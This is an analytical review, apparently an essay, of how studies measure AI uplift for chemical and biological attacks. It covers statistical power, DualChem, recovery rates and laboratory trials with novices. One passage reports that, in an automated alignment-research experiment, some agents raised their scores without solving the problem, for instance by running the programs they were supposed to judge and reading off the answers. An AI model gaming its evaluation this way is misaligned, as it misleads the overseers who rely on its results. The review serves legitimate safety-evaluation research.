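### How large an uplift could the study have missed?

With 45 assisted and 92 web-only plans, the generative comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, before correcting for multiple tests. After correcting for 20 tests, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percent of the scale, these differences would be gains of about 10 and 14 percent of the scale.

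On those assumptions, a model with a true generative uplift of exactly 10 percent of the scale would have only about a 39 percent chance of producing a significant result on a given measure. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 120 people in each group. Even then, the measured gain would fall below the required 10 percent about half the time. A study with this rule can therefore be expected to flag only models well above the threshold. Using several measures gives a model more chances to meet the rule, but the measures probably overlap heavily, because a grader who finds a plan inaccurate is also likely to think it will fail.

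The revisionist comparison was more sensitive because it compared two scores from the same person. If the correlation between those scores was 0.6, it could have detected a gain of about 7.5 percent of the scale before the correction and about 10 percent after it. This may be another reason the only chemistry signal appeared there.

The chemistry result therefore shows only that the model did not pass a strict test. It does not show that the true uplift was below 10 percent of the scale, which would require a confidence interval wholly below that figure.

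### Comparing plans with past attacks

To judge whether the model's help was reliable enough to be dangerous, the researchers compared the experts' ratings with a database of past plots. Of 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 (55 percent) led to its use and 11 (3 percent) caused at least 100 casualties. The researchers used these percentages as thresholds. For each rating, they took the lower of the technical and operational averages, which was 11 percent in both cases, so the plans were below the threshold for use and above the threshold for 100 casualties.

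Neither comparison measures uplift, because neither includes the web-only group. Experts would quite plausibly have given the web-only plans a 9 percent chance of causing mass casualties too, since the study found no technical uplift in chemistry. In that case, the web-only plans would have exceeded the 3 percent threshold without any help from the model.

The experts' percentages are also hard to compare with historical ones. The technical experts gave the assisted plans practically the same chance of causing mass casualties as of being carried out, which implies that almost every successful attack would cause mass casualties. In the historical data, only 11 of the 214 uses (about 5 percent) did. Part of the gap may come from the scenario, which specified an attack meant to harm at least 100 people, while many past attackers may have had smaller aims. The graders may also have overestimated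 how often a plan that looks workable succeeds.

If researchers overestimate every group by the same amount, the error cancels out when they compare groups to estimate uplift, but it remains when they compare a single group with a historical rate. They could test reliability better by comparing the assisted and web-only plans on the same scale, then using the historical figures to discuss whether the difference matters.

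### Retesting after mitigation

After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help that had raised scores, and updated its content filters. The changes mainly concerned the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues report that in follow-up tests with the same framework, the model "no longer exceeded the pre-specified thresholds". They do not give the number of participants, scores or intervals for these tests, or say whether new people took part.

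They also do not say which thresholds they mean. If they mean all of them, fewer than 10 percent of the rated work reached expert level and no more than 70 percent of the assisted plans involved technical instruction. That would be a drastic change from the first test and would suggest that the model was refusing most requests. If they mean only those for material uplift, a much smaller change would have been enough.

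A model that narrowly passes a threshold can also fail the next test without having changed, because chance may have helped it pass the first time. One table in the paper lists the radiological result as slightly above the threshold. A smaller retest would have less statistical power, making failure even more likely. The mitigations may well have worked, but readers can't tell how well without knowing the size of the retest and the uplift it measured.

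The model did not cross the threshold for material uplift in chemistry. The paper recommends, as a low-to-medium priority, finding out why the model improved existing chemical plans on key operational measures. A first step would be to check how much of the improvement remains when a comparison group also gets a second day.

### DualChem

DualChem tests answers to separate questions instead of whole plans. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them so that each could come from an ordinary researcher or from someone with harmful aims. Scale AI developed the set with advice on its scope from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

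Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 percent. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a model's help and about 48 percent with it.

This result is hard to compare with Amazon's because the two studies tested different people on different tasks. It looks much stronger, and 16 points would exceed Amazon's size requirement, but a participant with a chemistry degree would have been too qualified for the Amazon study. Novices might gain more than 16 points because they have more to learn, or less because they may be worse at asking a model precise questions and spotting bad answers.

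Sehwag's announcement, which summarises a longer research paper, omits how many people took part, how uncertain the scores are, which model they used, whether the same people worked with and without it, and what the unassisted participants could use instead. Each of these could change what the 16 points mean.

How to interpret the gain may depend most on which tools the unassisted participants had. If they had no web access, the gain is relative to memory alone, and a search engine might have provided much of the same benefit. If they could search freely, the gain is closer to the uplift that developers' safety rules refer to. A biology study by Zhang and colleagues, also published by Scale AI, did compare assisted novices with an internet-only group. Practice could also explain part of the improvement if the same people answered first without help and then with it.

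The number of participants determines how much confidence the gain deserves. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

| People per group | Measured gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 points | −2 to 34 points |
| 20 | 16 points | 8 to 24 points |
| 50 | 16 points | 11 to 21 points |

With five people in each group, the result would be compatible with no uplift. Having each person answer hundreds of questions would not solve this. If each person answered all 600, each group would produce 3,000 answers, and an analysis that treated them as independent would give an interval of roughly 14 to 18 points. That interval would be far too narrow, because the answers come from only five people and one unusually good chemist could affect 600 of them.

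Assisted participants scored 48 percent, close to the 50 percent that the models averaged on their own and 19 points below the best model. If participants had an average model, they could have reached their score by copying its answers. The 16-point gain would then mostly reflect the difference between the model's knowledge and theirs, and a better model would raise it automatically. If they had the best model, they must have ignored or introduced errors into many correct answers, and training them to use it might produce a larger gain than improving the model.

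### What question answering leaves out

DualChem gave participants ready-made questions, which they could pass to the model word for word unless the rules prevented it. Someone planning a synthesis has to write their own questions, and a novice may leave out the fact that determines the answer. A model could therefore help people more with set questions than with planning. It could also help them less, because someone planning can ask the model what to consider next, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

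Correct answers to separate questions also may not fit together in a plan. For example, a student planning the two-step route to aspirin from oil of wintergreen might correctly answer a question about each reaction, then write a plan whose second step uses more salicylic acid than the first would produce. Each answer would earn full marks, but an expert grading the plan would notice the mismatch. A model could help by keeping track of the quantities across both steps, and a question-answering test would not measure that benefit either.

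A test usually gives every question equal weight, but a plan may depend on one decision that people find especially hard. The average score can rise by 16 points without increasing the number of workable plans if a model helps with everything except that decision, and it may hardly change even though many more plans become workable if the model helps with that decision alone. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, recommends identifying the bottleneck that a model removes or weakens, and stating what the person could already do and what physical obstacles would remain. An average over 600 questions provides none of this information, although scores for each type of question might help locate a bottleneck.

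Multiple-choice tests leave out even more, because the correct answer is among the options. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark's four-option chemistry questions, where random guessing would average 25 percent. The report notes that this test does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

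DualChem does examine how models respond to risk. Sehwag reports that models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous but usually gave a substantive answer anyway. Recognising the risk was only weakly linked to refusing. Models and experts also differed considerably in how serious they judged the risk to be. These results suggest that safeguards would not remove much of the measured help, at least for ambiguous questions. They don't show that answering was wrong, since the experts wrote questions that a legitimate chemist might ask.

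For the same reason, the 16-point gain does not measure danger. The same help would benefit a graduate student trying to fix a failing experiment, and most people who ask such questions probably have ordinary reasons. To find out whether the gain extends to planning, researchers could ask each participant to answer questions about an everyday compound and write a full plan for making it, with some participants using a model and others only the web. If those using the model gave better answers but wrote no better plans, the researchers could look at where the advantage was lost.

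## What does a recovery rate say about uplift?

In the DualChem study, participants scored about 32 percent without a model's help and 48 percent with it, while the best model scored about 67 percent by itself. The 16-point gain closed 46 percent of the gap between the unaided participants and the best model. That share is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

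A rate of 0 means the intervention did not change the score, and a rate of 1, or 100 percent, means it raised the score to the reference. The rate depends heavily on the choice of reference. The average model scored about 50 percent on DualChem, and if that were the reference, the same 16-point gain would be a recovery of 89 percent.

Here is an invented example in which a score rises from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale.

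| Reference score | Gap to close | Rise | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

Suppose an internet-only group scores 45 on the same scale. That is 5 points higher than the score after the intervention, so neither recovery rate shows an advantage over the web. The formula doesn't include the internet-only score, which could be 10 or 90 without changing either rate.

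### Where the measure comes from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure as "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To study how people might supervise AI models more capable than themselves, they used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its score. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The measure is the larger model's score after training on the small model's labels, rescaled so that the small model's score is 0 and the larger model's score after training on correct answers is 1.

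With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, a change to the training method raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the basic method usually recovered only about 10 percent.

All three scores in this formula come from models, which Burns and colleagues counted as an advantage because experiments run faster without human participants. The "before" score comes from the supervisor, a different model from the one that produces the "after" score. In dangerous-capability work, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) reported results as a share of such a gap.

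Science teachers have used a similar measure, called "normalized gain", for much longer. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a class's improvement divided by the most it could have improved, so the reference is always a perfect score. Normalized gain does measure people's improvement, but a class that closes 40 percent of the gap might have done as well with a good textbook.

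### Why the before score is not a counterfactual baseline

A before score measures how well a model or a person did before the intervention, while a counterfactual baseline is how well they would have done without it, allowing for other tools. The two can differ even when no people are involved. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some large models trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than models of the same size without that training. A large model could therefore beat its supervisor, which makes the recovery rate positive, and still do worse than it would have without the training.

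*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second ratio, which compares the result with the simpler alternative of training the strong model directly on the small labelled set that the weak model learned from. In an uplift study, an internet-only group provides the same kind of comparison.

A before score can also be low for reasons unrelated to ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of models, notes that readers often can't tell why a model did badly. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to draw it out, or safeguards may have held the score down. Suppose a model scores 20 with a careless prompt but would have scored 35 with a careful one. If its score then rises to 40 and the reference score is 70, the recovery rate is 40 percent measured from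 20 but only 14 percent measured from 35. STREAM asks developers to report which safeguards were active and how they prompted the model, which would help readers judge the before score.

### Why small gaps make the rate unstable

A recovery rate divides one measured difference by another, and both contain error. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, explains that a ratio "goes astray" when its divisor is noisy and close to zero. The table below applies Fieller's method, the standard way to calculate confidence intervals for ratios, to four invented results. Each of the three mean scores has a standard error of 3 points, about what a group of 45 people would produce if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20.

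| Gap to close | Rise | Recovery rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 20 points | 40% | 25% to 54% |
| 20 points | 8 points | 40% | −2% to 78% |
| 10 points | 4 points | 40% | −115% to 150% |
| 5 points | 2 points | 40% | No limits |

In the last row, the data don't rule out any recovery rate. The measured gap of 5 points is not significantly different from zero, and if the true gap might be zero, the ratio could be anything. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) concludes that such a ratio "has no value to report". But if researchers publish only the results with finite intervals, those intervals will contain the true value less than 95 percent of the time.

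In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one reference model solved only 7.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. The gap between it and the weak model could be at most 7.4 points, so each extra point of accuracy changed the recovery rate by at least 13 points. On two other tests, a weak model beat the reference, and the paper leaves those recovery rates blank. That was the right choice, because a negative gap can make failure look like success. If the reference score is 75 and a model's score falls from 80 to 70, the formula gives a recovery of 200 percent.

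*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) also reports recovery rates, but finds no meaningful insight in how they vary between weak models and relies on plain accuracy for a more detailed picture. Changing the weak model changes the before score and therefore the gap, so two recovery rates can differ even when the final scores are identical.

### How the spacing of the scale changes the rate

Renumbering a scale from 0–10 to 1–11 changes the ratio of two scores but not the recovery rate, because the extra point cancels out in both differences. Changing the spacing between scores can change the recovery rate. Suppose an intervention raises the share of correct steps in ten-step plans from 80 to 90 percent, and the reference is 100 percent. The recovery rate is then 50 percent. If mistakes are independent, the share of these same plans with no mistakes rises from 11 to 35 percent, a recovery rate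 of only 27 percent.

The mix of questions has a similar effect. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a test score as an average over questions of particular difficulties. Suppose a 100-question test has 20 easy questions, 20 medium ones, 30 hard ones and 30 that nobody can answer. Novices can answer the easy questions, novices with help can also answer the medium ones, and experts can answer those and the hard ones. The scores are 20, 40 and 70, so the recovery rate is 40 percent. If the test's writers replace 20 of the hard questions with medium ones, the scores become 20, 60 and 70, and the rate doubles to 80 percent, although nobody's ability has changed. A test with no medium questions would show no recovery. The paper proves more generally that if an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty between a test's questions, repeating the test won't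 reveal it.

Recovery rates can also favour people who start with higher scores. If novices improve from 20 to 40 and trained chemists from 60 to 80, both gain 20 points, but the novices recover 25 percent of their gap to a perfect score of 100 and the chemists recover 50 percent. If a study reported only recovery rates, the model would appear to have helped the chemists twice as much.

Nissen and colleagues looked for this bias in the scores of 4,551 students on 89 science and mathematics courses. They compared normalized gain with Cohen's *d*, which measures improvement in standard deviations. Normalized gain was higher in classes with higher starting scores (a correlation of 0.43), while *d* had no reliable relationship with them. They also compared men and women on 43 courses. Men started with higher scores on nearly all of these courses, and they improved more than women on 33 of them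 by normalized gain but on only 22 by *d*. Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalized gain is biased, but this assumes that *d* is the fairer measure, and students who start with more knowledge may really learn more. Either way, the choice of measure affected which group seemed to improve more.

Averaging individual recovery rates is riskier than calculating one rate from the group's mean scores. A participant whose score falls from 90 to 60 has a rate of −300 percent against a perfect score of 100, while no one's rate can exceed +100 percent. If nine people each recover 40 percent and the tenth has a rate of −300 percent, the average is 6 percent.

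### Comparing interventions on one test

These problems mostly disappear when researchers compare several interventions on the same test, with the same before score and the same reference. The intervention with the highest recovery rate then also has the highest final score, and the rate shows how much room for improvement is left.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for training a strong model with a weak one, and their best result was a recovery of 23 percent. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97 percent. Both groups used the same pair of models and the same test, so the two figures are directly comparable. In the full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that they chose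 this pair partly because the gap between the two models was large, which keeps the ratio stable.

The figures are much weaker evidence of how the methods would perform on other tests. The agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics but 47 percent in coding, and their second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Some agents also raised the score without solving the problem. In one coding task, an agent found that it could run the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. The researchers disqualified such entries, but a reader could not have distinguished them from real successes by the recovery rate alone.

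A fair comparison may also require updating the reference. Burns and colleagues found that one kind of extra training improved their student models, but it also improved the reference models, which were trained on correct answers. They therefore gave the reference models the same extra training, and the recovery rate still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points. This makes it less likely that the gain was just a general improvement measured against an outdated reference.

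Even the jump from 23 to 97 percent is not uplift in the sense used for chemistry. Anthropic introduced the experiment by asking whether models could give alignment researchers "uplift", but the agents did the research themselves instead of assisting a group of researchers.

### Turning a recovery rate into a claim about uplift

To measure uplift, a recovery rate must use scores from people instead of models, and it must replace the before score with a counterfactual baseline, which is what people would score with the other tools available to them. Suppose novices score 20 without any tools, 45 with the web and 52 with the web and a model, while experts score 70. Measured from 20, the recovery rate is 64 percent, but the web alone accounts for 25 of the 32 points gained. Measured from 45, the uplift is 7 points and the recovery rate is 28 percent, which is the share of the gap between novices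 with the web and experts that the model closes. This second rate describes uplift, but it is much less certain. With the same standard errors as before, its confidence interval runs from −6 to 57 percent, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference.

Finally, researchers need to know how scores relate to success, because closing 28 percent of the gap in scores may close a different share of the gap in workable plans. If individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, that share depends on the score at which a plan becomes workable.

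| Score a plan needs to work | Web only | Web and model | Experts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 73% | 93% | 38% |
| 80 | 4% | 8% | 31% | 15% |

The average scores are the same in both rows. Researchers have to try the plans in a laboratory to find out which row is closer to the truth, or whether any single cut-off separates plans that work from plans that fail. They can do this safely with harmless everyday compounds.

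## Does a better plan make success in the laboratory more likely?

Scores for written plans are relevant to safety only if people with better plans are more likely to succeed in the laboratory, and there is very little direct evidence on this in chemistry. There appears to be no public randomised trial in which novices attempted chemical syntheses by hand with and without an AI model.

A 2025 forum post, *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, proposed a similar study. Researchers would recruit people with at most high-school training in synthesis, perhaps computer science graduates, and give them equipment, a budget, a model and a harmless goal such as making ibuprofen. They would then see how success varied with the model's ability and the task's difficulty. The proposal doesn't mention a group without a model, which researchers would need to measure uplift. It does mention a practical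 obstacle, that few universities would let untrained people work in a laboratory.

Existing chemistry work addresses other questions. In *Supporting Undergraduate Students' Learning in Practical Chemistry Courses through AI-Supported Experimental Design*, students on an advanced course used AI to design a manual for analysing real samples and then did the practical work. The paper describes a teaching method and doesn't compare students with and without AI. Lab Manager's *Yale Launches AI Platform That Generates Experimental Chemistry Protocols* reports that a system called MOSAIC supported the synthesis of more than 35 new compounds. AI-written procedures can therefore work, at least for research chemists, but a count of successes doesn't show how many procedures failed or how well a beginner could have used them.

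### How a gain in planning carries over to the bench

Suppose nobody succeeds without a workable plan and some people fail even with one. The share of people who succeed is then the share who have a workable plan multiplied by the success rate among those who have one. The figures below are invented.

| | People with a workable plan | Success rate among them | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40% | 30% | 12% |
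| Model helps with planning only | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Model helps with planning and at the bench | 60% | 45% | 27% |

If the model helps only with planning, it raises the success rate by 20 points for written plans but by only 6 points in the laboratory, although it multiplies both rates by 1.5. If the model also helps people notice and fix mistakes as they work, it multiplies the laboratory success rate by 2.25, and a study of written plans would underestimate this relative effect.

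The middle row assumes that people who needed the model's help to make a workable plan are as skilled in the laboratory as everyone else, but they may be less skilled. If only 10 percent of them succeed, overall success rises from 12 to 14 percent, and most of the planning uplift does not carry over to the laboratory.

Researchers also have to check that the plans they call workable do work. The UK AI Security Institute scored AI-written biology protocols from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. It then tried selected protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. This tests whether a protocol can work, but not whether a novice can make it work.

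### Why biology is only a partial guide

The closest evidence on novices comes from biology. Like chemistry, biology requires people to follow a long procedure in order, measure accurately, use unfamiliar equipment and recognise when something has gone wrong. A model that can't explain a biology instrument to a beginner may well fail to explain a chemistry one too.

But mistakes have different consequences in cell culture and chemical synthesis. Living cells need regular attention and can die over a weekend, while a bottle of salicylic acid can be left on the shelf. On the other hand, cells multiply, so a culture that has lost half its cells may recover, whereas a student who spills half the aspirin has lost it. Losses also accumulate over a synthesis. If each of three successive reactions gives 60 percent of the possible product, only 22 percent is left at the end.

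The models may be better at one subject than the other. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, their lead over PhD holders in 2025 was larger in biology than in chemistry, though chemistry was catching up quickly. Chemistry novices can also burn themselves or breathe in fumes, so a trial would need close supervision, and the supervisors might give both groups hints. It is hard to say whether these differences would make uplift larger or smaller in a chemistry laboratory than in a biology one.

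### Large gains at the computer

In their biology study, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on work done entirely at a computer. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the web alone, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models were right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large effect. They did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

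The exception was the set for which the researchers had given all participants the key published paper. Participants without AI scored 58 percent and those with it scored 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper meant participants had to read for information instead of searching for it. If so, much of the model's value on other tasks may have come from finding the right material. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants and the models sometimes refused to help.

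Models working alone often outscored the people using them, but on a very difficult general exam, assisted novices scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

Deferring to the model is a good strategy when it is usually a better judge than the user. But if the model is wrong about something that takes days to test in a laboratory, a user who defers to it can lose days of work.

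### Small or uncertain gains at the bench

Hong and colleagues ran their trial of 153 novices for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Participants worked alone in an equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

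Only 5.2 percent of the assisted group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the three core tasks. But the assisted group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with about an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all.

Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This is reasonable if "large" means a threefold gain or more, but it would be too strong if "large" included a doubling, which neither the main comparison nor the pooled estimate rules out.

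Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected much better results. They predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the assisted group would finish the core tasks, so they were too optimistic about novices in general as well as about AI. They also expected danger to increase less than success in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

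A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more positive but inconclusive result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to make a protein, a common three-day procedure. Five could use only the web, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about half the time.

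After a second attempt, four out of five had succeeded with the model. The paper reports three out of five without it, but its counts (one success at first and one more later) add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone.

| Study | Type of work | People | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
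| Zhang and colleagues | Computer tasks | 57 | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | One laboratory procedure, first attempt | 10 | 1 of 5 succeeded | 3 of 5 succeeded |

Newer models can't explain why the computer study found so much more uplift than the Active Site trial, because participants in both used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since finishing three hard tasks is a much stricter test than an average over many questions. A fairer comparison uses the 1.42-fold gain on a typical laboratory task, which has an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. With a starting accuracy of 5 percent, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a gain of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times, so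 the two intervals barely overlap.

Even this comparison slightly favours the computer tasks. On one laboratory task, 55 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, so help could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. Still, the results suggest that the benefit is considerably smaller in the laboratory than in answering questions.

The UK AI Security Institute gives a more optimistic account of its own unpublished studies, in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but it doesn't say how many would have succeeded without one. It also reports that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between use and success on the task they analysed. Such a link would be hard to interpret, because people who are making progress have more to ask about.

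### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Many readers thought the Active Site result confirmed that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and the American research institute RAND offered another explanation. They went back to the assisted group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task. Before starting the bench work, participants had to make design decisions that they could make entirely on a computer.

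The original analysis counted 56 people as getting the relevant choice right, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21 percent) succeeded, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted based on what people used in their final attempt.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
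|---|---|---|
| In the assisted group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Made workable choices | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

After the recount, the success rate in the practical work nearly doubled, from 21 to 41 percent. Of the 60 people who requested materials, more failed at the planning stage (31) than in the practical work (17).

These counts are the closest the published studies come to showing how much a better plan helps. A workable plan was necessary, but most people who had one still failed. If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If only the laboratory work had improved, and everyone who made workable choices had succeeded, there would have been 29. Better advice and better laboratory work would therefore have added similar numbers of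 successes.

The first of these estimates is probably too high. People who made good choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might have succeeded less often even with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that the practical success rate "could be as high as" 41 percent.

They attribute many of the bad choices to the models, which often gave incorrect advice. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' observation that assisted participants requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group but were no more likely to request the right ones. The assisted group was ahead at every step that the trial tracked except finishing this task.

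The recount covers only the assisted group, so it shows why those people failed but not how much the models helped or hurt them. Internet-only participants may have made just as many bad choices for other reasons. The researchers also picked this part of the trial because they expected models to be useful there, and other tasks may have depended more on manual skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters because novices write many of them. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift. How much more is uncertain, because participants would still have to trust the correct advice and carry it out.

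People also need good advice after the work has started. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models in 2025 scored almost 90 percent higher than human experts on written questions about failed experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a newer test that is closer to real laboratory work, gave weaker results. Five AI agents received the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and had to say what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The agents usually interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

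An expert can supply that sort of hint, but a novice usually can't. The 41 percent may understate the models' ability, because the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided. As with synthesis routes, a different choice could have been just as good.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as how a delicate movement should feel or when a result looks wrong. A cook who has made a sauce a hundred times knows when to take it off the heat, and a recipe that says "until thick" doesn't fully convey that knowledge. If laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, then a model that writes excellent plans should make little difference to a beginner.

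The trials offer considerable support for this view. Active Site's novices had a stocked laboratory, eight weeks and some of the best models then available, yet hardly any finished the core tasks. Of the 29 people who made workable choices on the recounted task, 17 still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, but it gave confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which they called the "red-button" problem. A text version avoided this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

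The trial also removed obstacles that someone working alone would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Each of these may require further know-how, some of it spread across a team rather than held by one person.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take the opposing view in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), a SecureBio article. They argue that "tacit knowledge" groups together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, that following a procedure reliably and recognising common failures take weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that causing harm may not require it, so a lack of laboratory experience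 offers little protection.

As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. Most of these people had teachers, however, so the figures are weaker evidence of how many could teach themselves.

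The Active Site trial provides better evidence for their view. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find one task hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet-only group managed it. The task that involved design decisions was harder than expected. At least in this trial, a task's difficulty did not simply follow from how much hands-on skill it seemed to need.

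In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) discuss an attacker who carried out complex chemical syntheses, and argue that models can put the elements of such success into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance on a difficult biological procedure to be accurate.

One successful attacker proves that the barrier can be overcome. That success provides little evidence of how high the barrier is, because people who tried and gave up rarely become case studies. The conversations with models have the usual limits of expert review. The Active Site participants, who had newer models, often got wrong answers and acted on them.

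Both sides can accept most of these findings. They disagree mainly about time and about which skills matter. Eight weeks of half-days is roughly a month of full-time work, which by Jia and colleagues' own estimates is barely enough to learn to follow a procedure reliably. Someone prepared to spend a year might get much further, with or without a model. A longer trial could show whether the internet-only group eventually catches up or the assisted group pulls ahead. For chemistry, researchers could separate planning from practical skill by giving some novices a correct written procedure for aspirin and asking others to find their own. Half of each group would have a model. If people with the correct procedure still failed often, and a model helped them, it would have to be helping with something other than the plan.

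### Should studies test experts instead of novices?

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to use a new model's abilities before novices can. If so, by the time a trial detects uplift among novices, people with more training may have had the same help for months or years. This concern has some historical support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out chemical attacks in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific training.

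The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, 300,000 of whom have the relevant training, and one person in a million would attempt an attack. On average, about 300 novices and 0.3 experts would make an attempt. The two groups would pose equal danger only if each expert were about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

An expert might have a 1 in 10 chance of success and a novice a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a model raised the novices' chance tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, a trial with 77 novices in each group could not detect the effect, because most likely nobody in either group would succeed. Trials of novices can measure uplift only on tasks that a fair number of them can complete, and those may not be the tasks that decide whether an attack succeeds. This is a good reason to study trained people too, whichever group is more dangerous.

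Experts do not necessarily gain more from a model, since they already know much of what it can tell them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study did not test experts with AI, so it can't show who benefits more. Outside safety research, scientists seem to find models less useful for laboratory work than for desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but benefit from it less in the laboratory.

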